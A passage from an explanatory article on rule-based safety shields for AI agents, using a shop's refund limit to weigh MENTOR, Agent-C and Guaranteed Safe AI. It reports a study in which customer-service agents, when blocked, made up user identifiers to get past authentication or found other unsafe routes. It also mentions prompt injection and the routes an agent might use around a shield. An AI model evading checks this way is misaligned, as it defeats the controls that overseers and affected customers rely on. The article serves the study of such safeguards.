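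In the refund example, suppose the translator writes the limit as 10,000, meaning cents, but the payment tool works in dollars. The rule is valid, but it allows refunds of up to $10,000 instead of $100. MENTOR checks for such errors by comparing the formal rules with example runs that a language model has labelled as allowed or forbidden. Anand and colleagues describe agreement as some evidence that the translation is right, but not proof. The model that labels the examples may share the translator's misunderstanding. Compliance dropped when the researchers used weaker models for the translation.

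A shield also needs correct facts. The amount of a refund is already a number, but deciding whether a traveller has an urgent reason requires interpreting text. MENTOR uses another language model for this, and if that model accepts an invented emergency, the solver will approve a booking that the manual forbids, even though its reasoning is valid. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a subtler error. A driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. This causes no trouble in an ordinary car, but it could kill a pedestrian if the system drives an ambulance, which may cross a red light.

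Free text is harder to check than tool calls. The refund agent could write "Your $250 refund is approved" without calling any tool, and a shield on the payment tool would not stop it. Software can enforce a format or a list of forbidden words exactly, but deciding whether a sentence makes a promise takes judgement, so it requires another fallible classifier. Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR does not suit tasks where the agent has to talk with people.

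### What blocking costs

An agent can still fail at its task after a check blocks its unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a check stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication or found another unsafe way to proceed.

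Agent-C had the opposite effect. It checks rules about the order of actions while the model is writing a call and replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The contrast suggests that when enforcement lowers task success, much of the loss comes from leaving the agent without a permitted next step, which MENTOR's suggestions are also meant to provide. But each result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest grade of certainty.

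Some errors may be unavoidable. Großmann cites work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In that work, classifiers did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context. Großmann also cites its argument that any fixed policy either lets such attacks through or blocks some legitimate requests.

### Guarantees relative to a specification

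Großmann also raises a more general objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that would combine a formal specification of safety, a world model that predicts the effects of actions, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification. He argues that such guarantees are conditional on the specification and the world model, and that assuming an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. He also cites a proof that, for sufficiently powerful systems, no program can always decide whether an action will cause harm.

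That proof doesn't apply to the refund shield because the shield doesn't assess harm. It only compares a number with 100 and looks up a record, so it can't guarantee that a refund is harmless, and it will approve a $90 payment to a fraudster. A rule about consequences, such as "do nothing that loses the shop money", would need a world model to predict them.

The best reply to Großmann accepts that the guarantee is conditional and points out that people can inspect and test the conditions. Marra and colleagues supply much of the basis for it. They note that explicit rules stay open to inspection while the system runs, which is not true of rules that training has absorbed into a network's parameters. They also suggest limiting a guarantee to stated operating conditions where a complete one is out of reach. The shop could test its refund shield like this:

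| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The payment tool is the only way to send money | Try to pay from the agent's account by every other route |
| The shield reads amounts in dollars | Propose refunds of $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01 |
| The agent can't create an approval | Try to write one from the agent's account |
| The rule covers split refunds | Propose three refunds of $90 for one order |

The last test would fail under the original rule, and the shop could correct the rule without retraining the agent. Passing all four tests would not prove that the assumptions hold, because a tester can miss a route that an agent later finds. But each failure identifies something to repair. By contrast, if a policy trained on a reward pays $250 without approval, the developer cannot find a line in its parameters that allowed the payment.

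This reply is strong for a refund limit, where every assumption has an obvious test. It is much weaker for a rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon". The main assumption there is that the software recognises every kind of help, including harmless-looking answers that a user can combine. Nobody can list all the cases needed to test that assumption.
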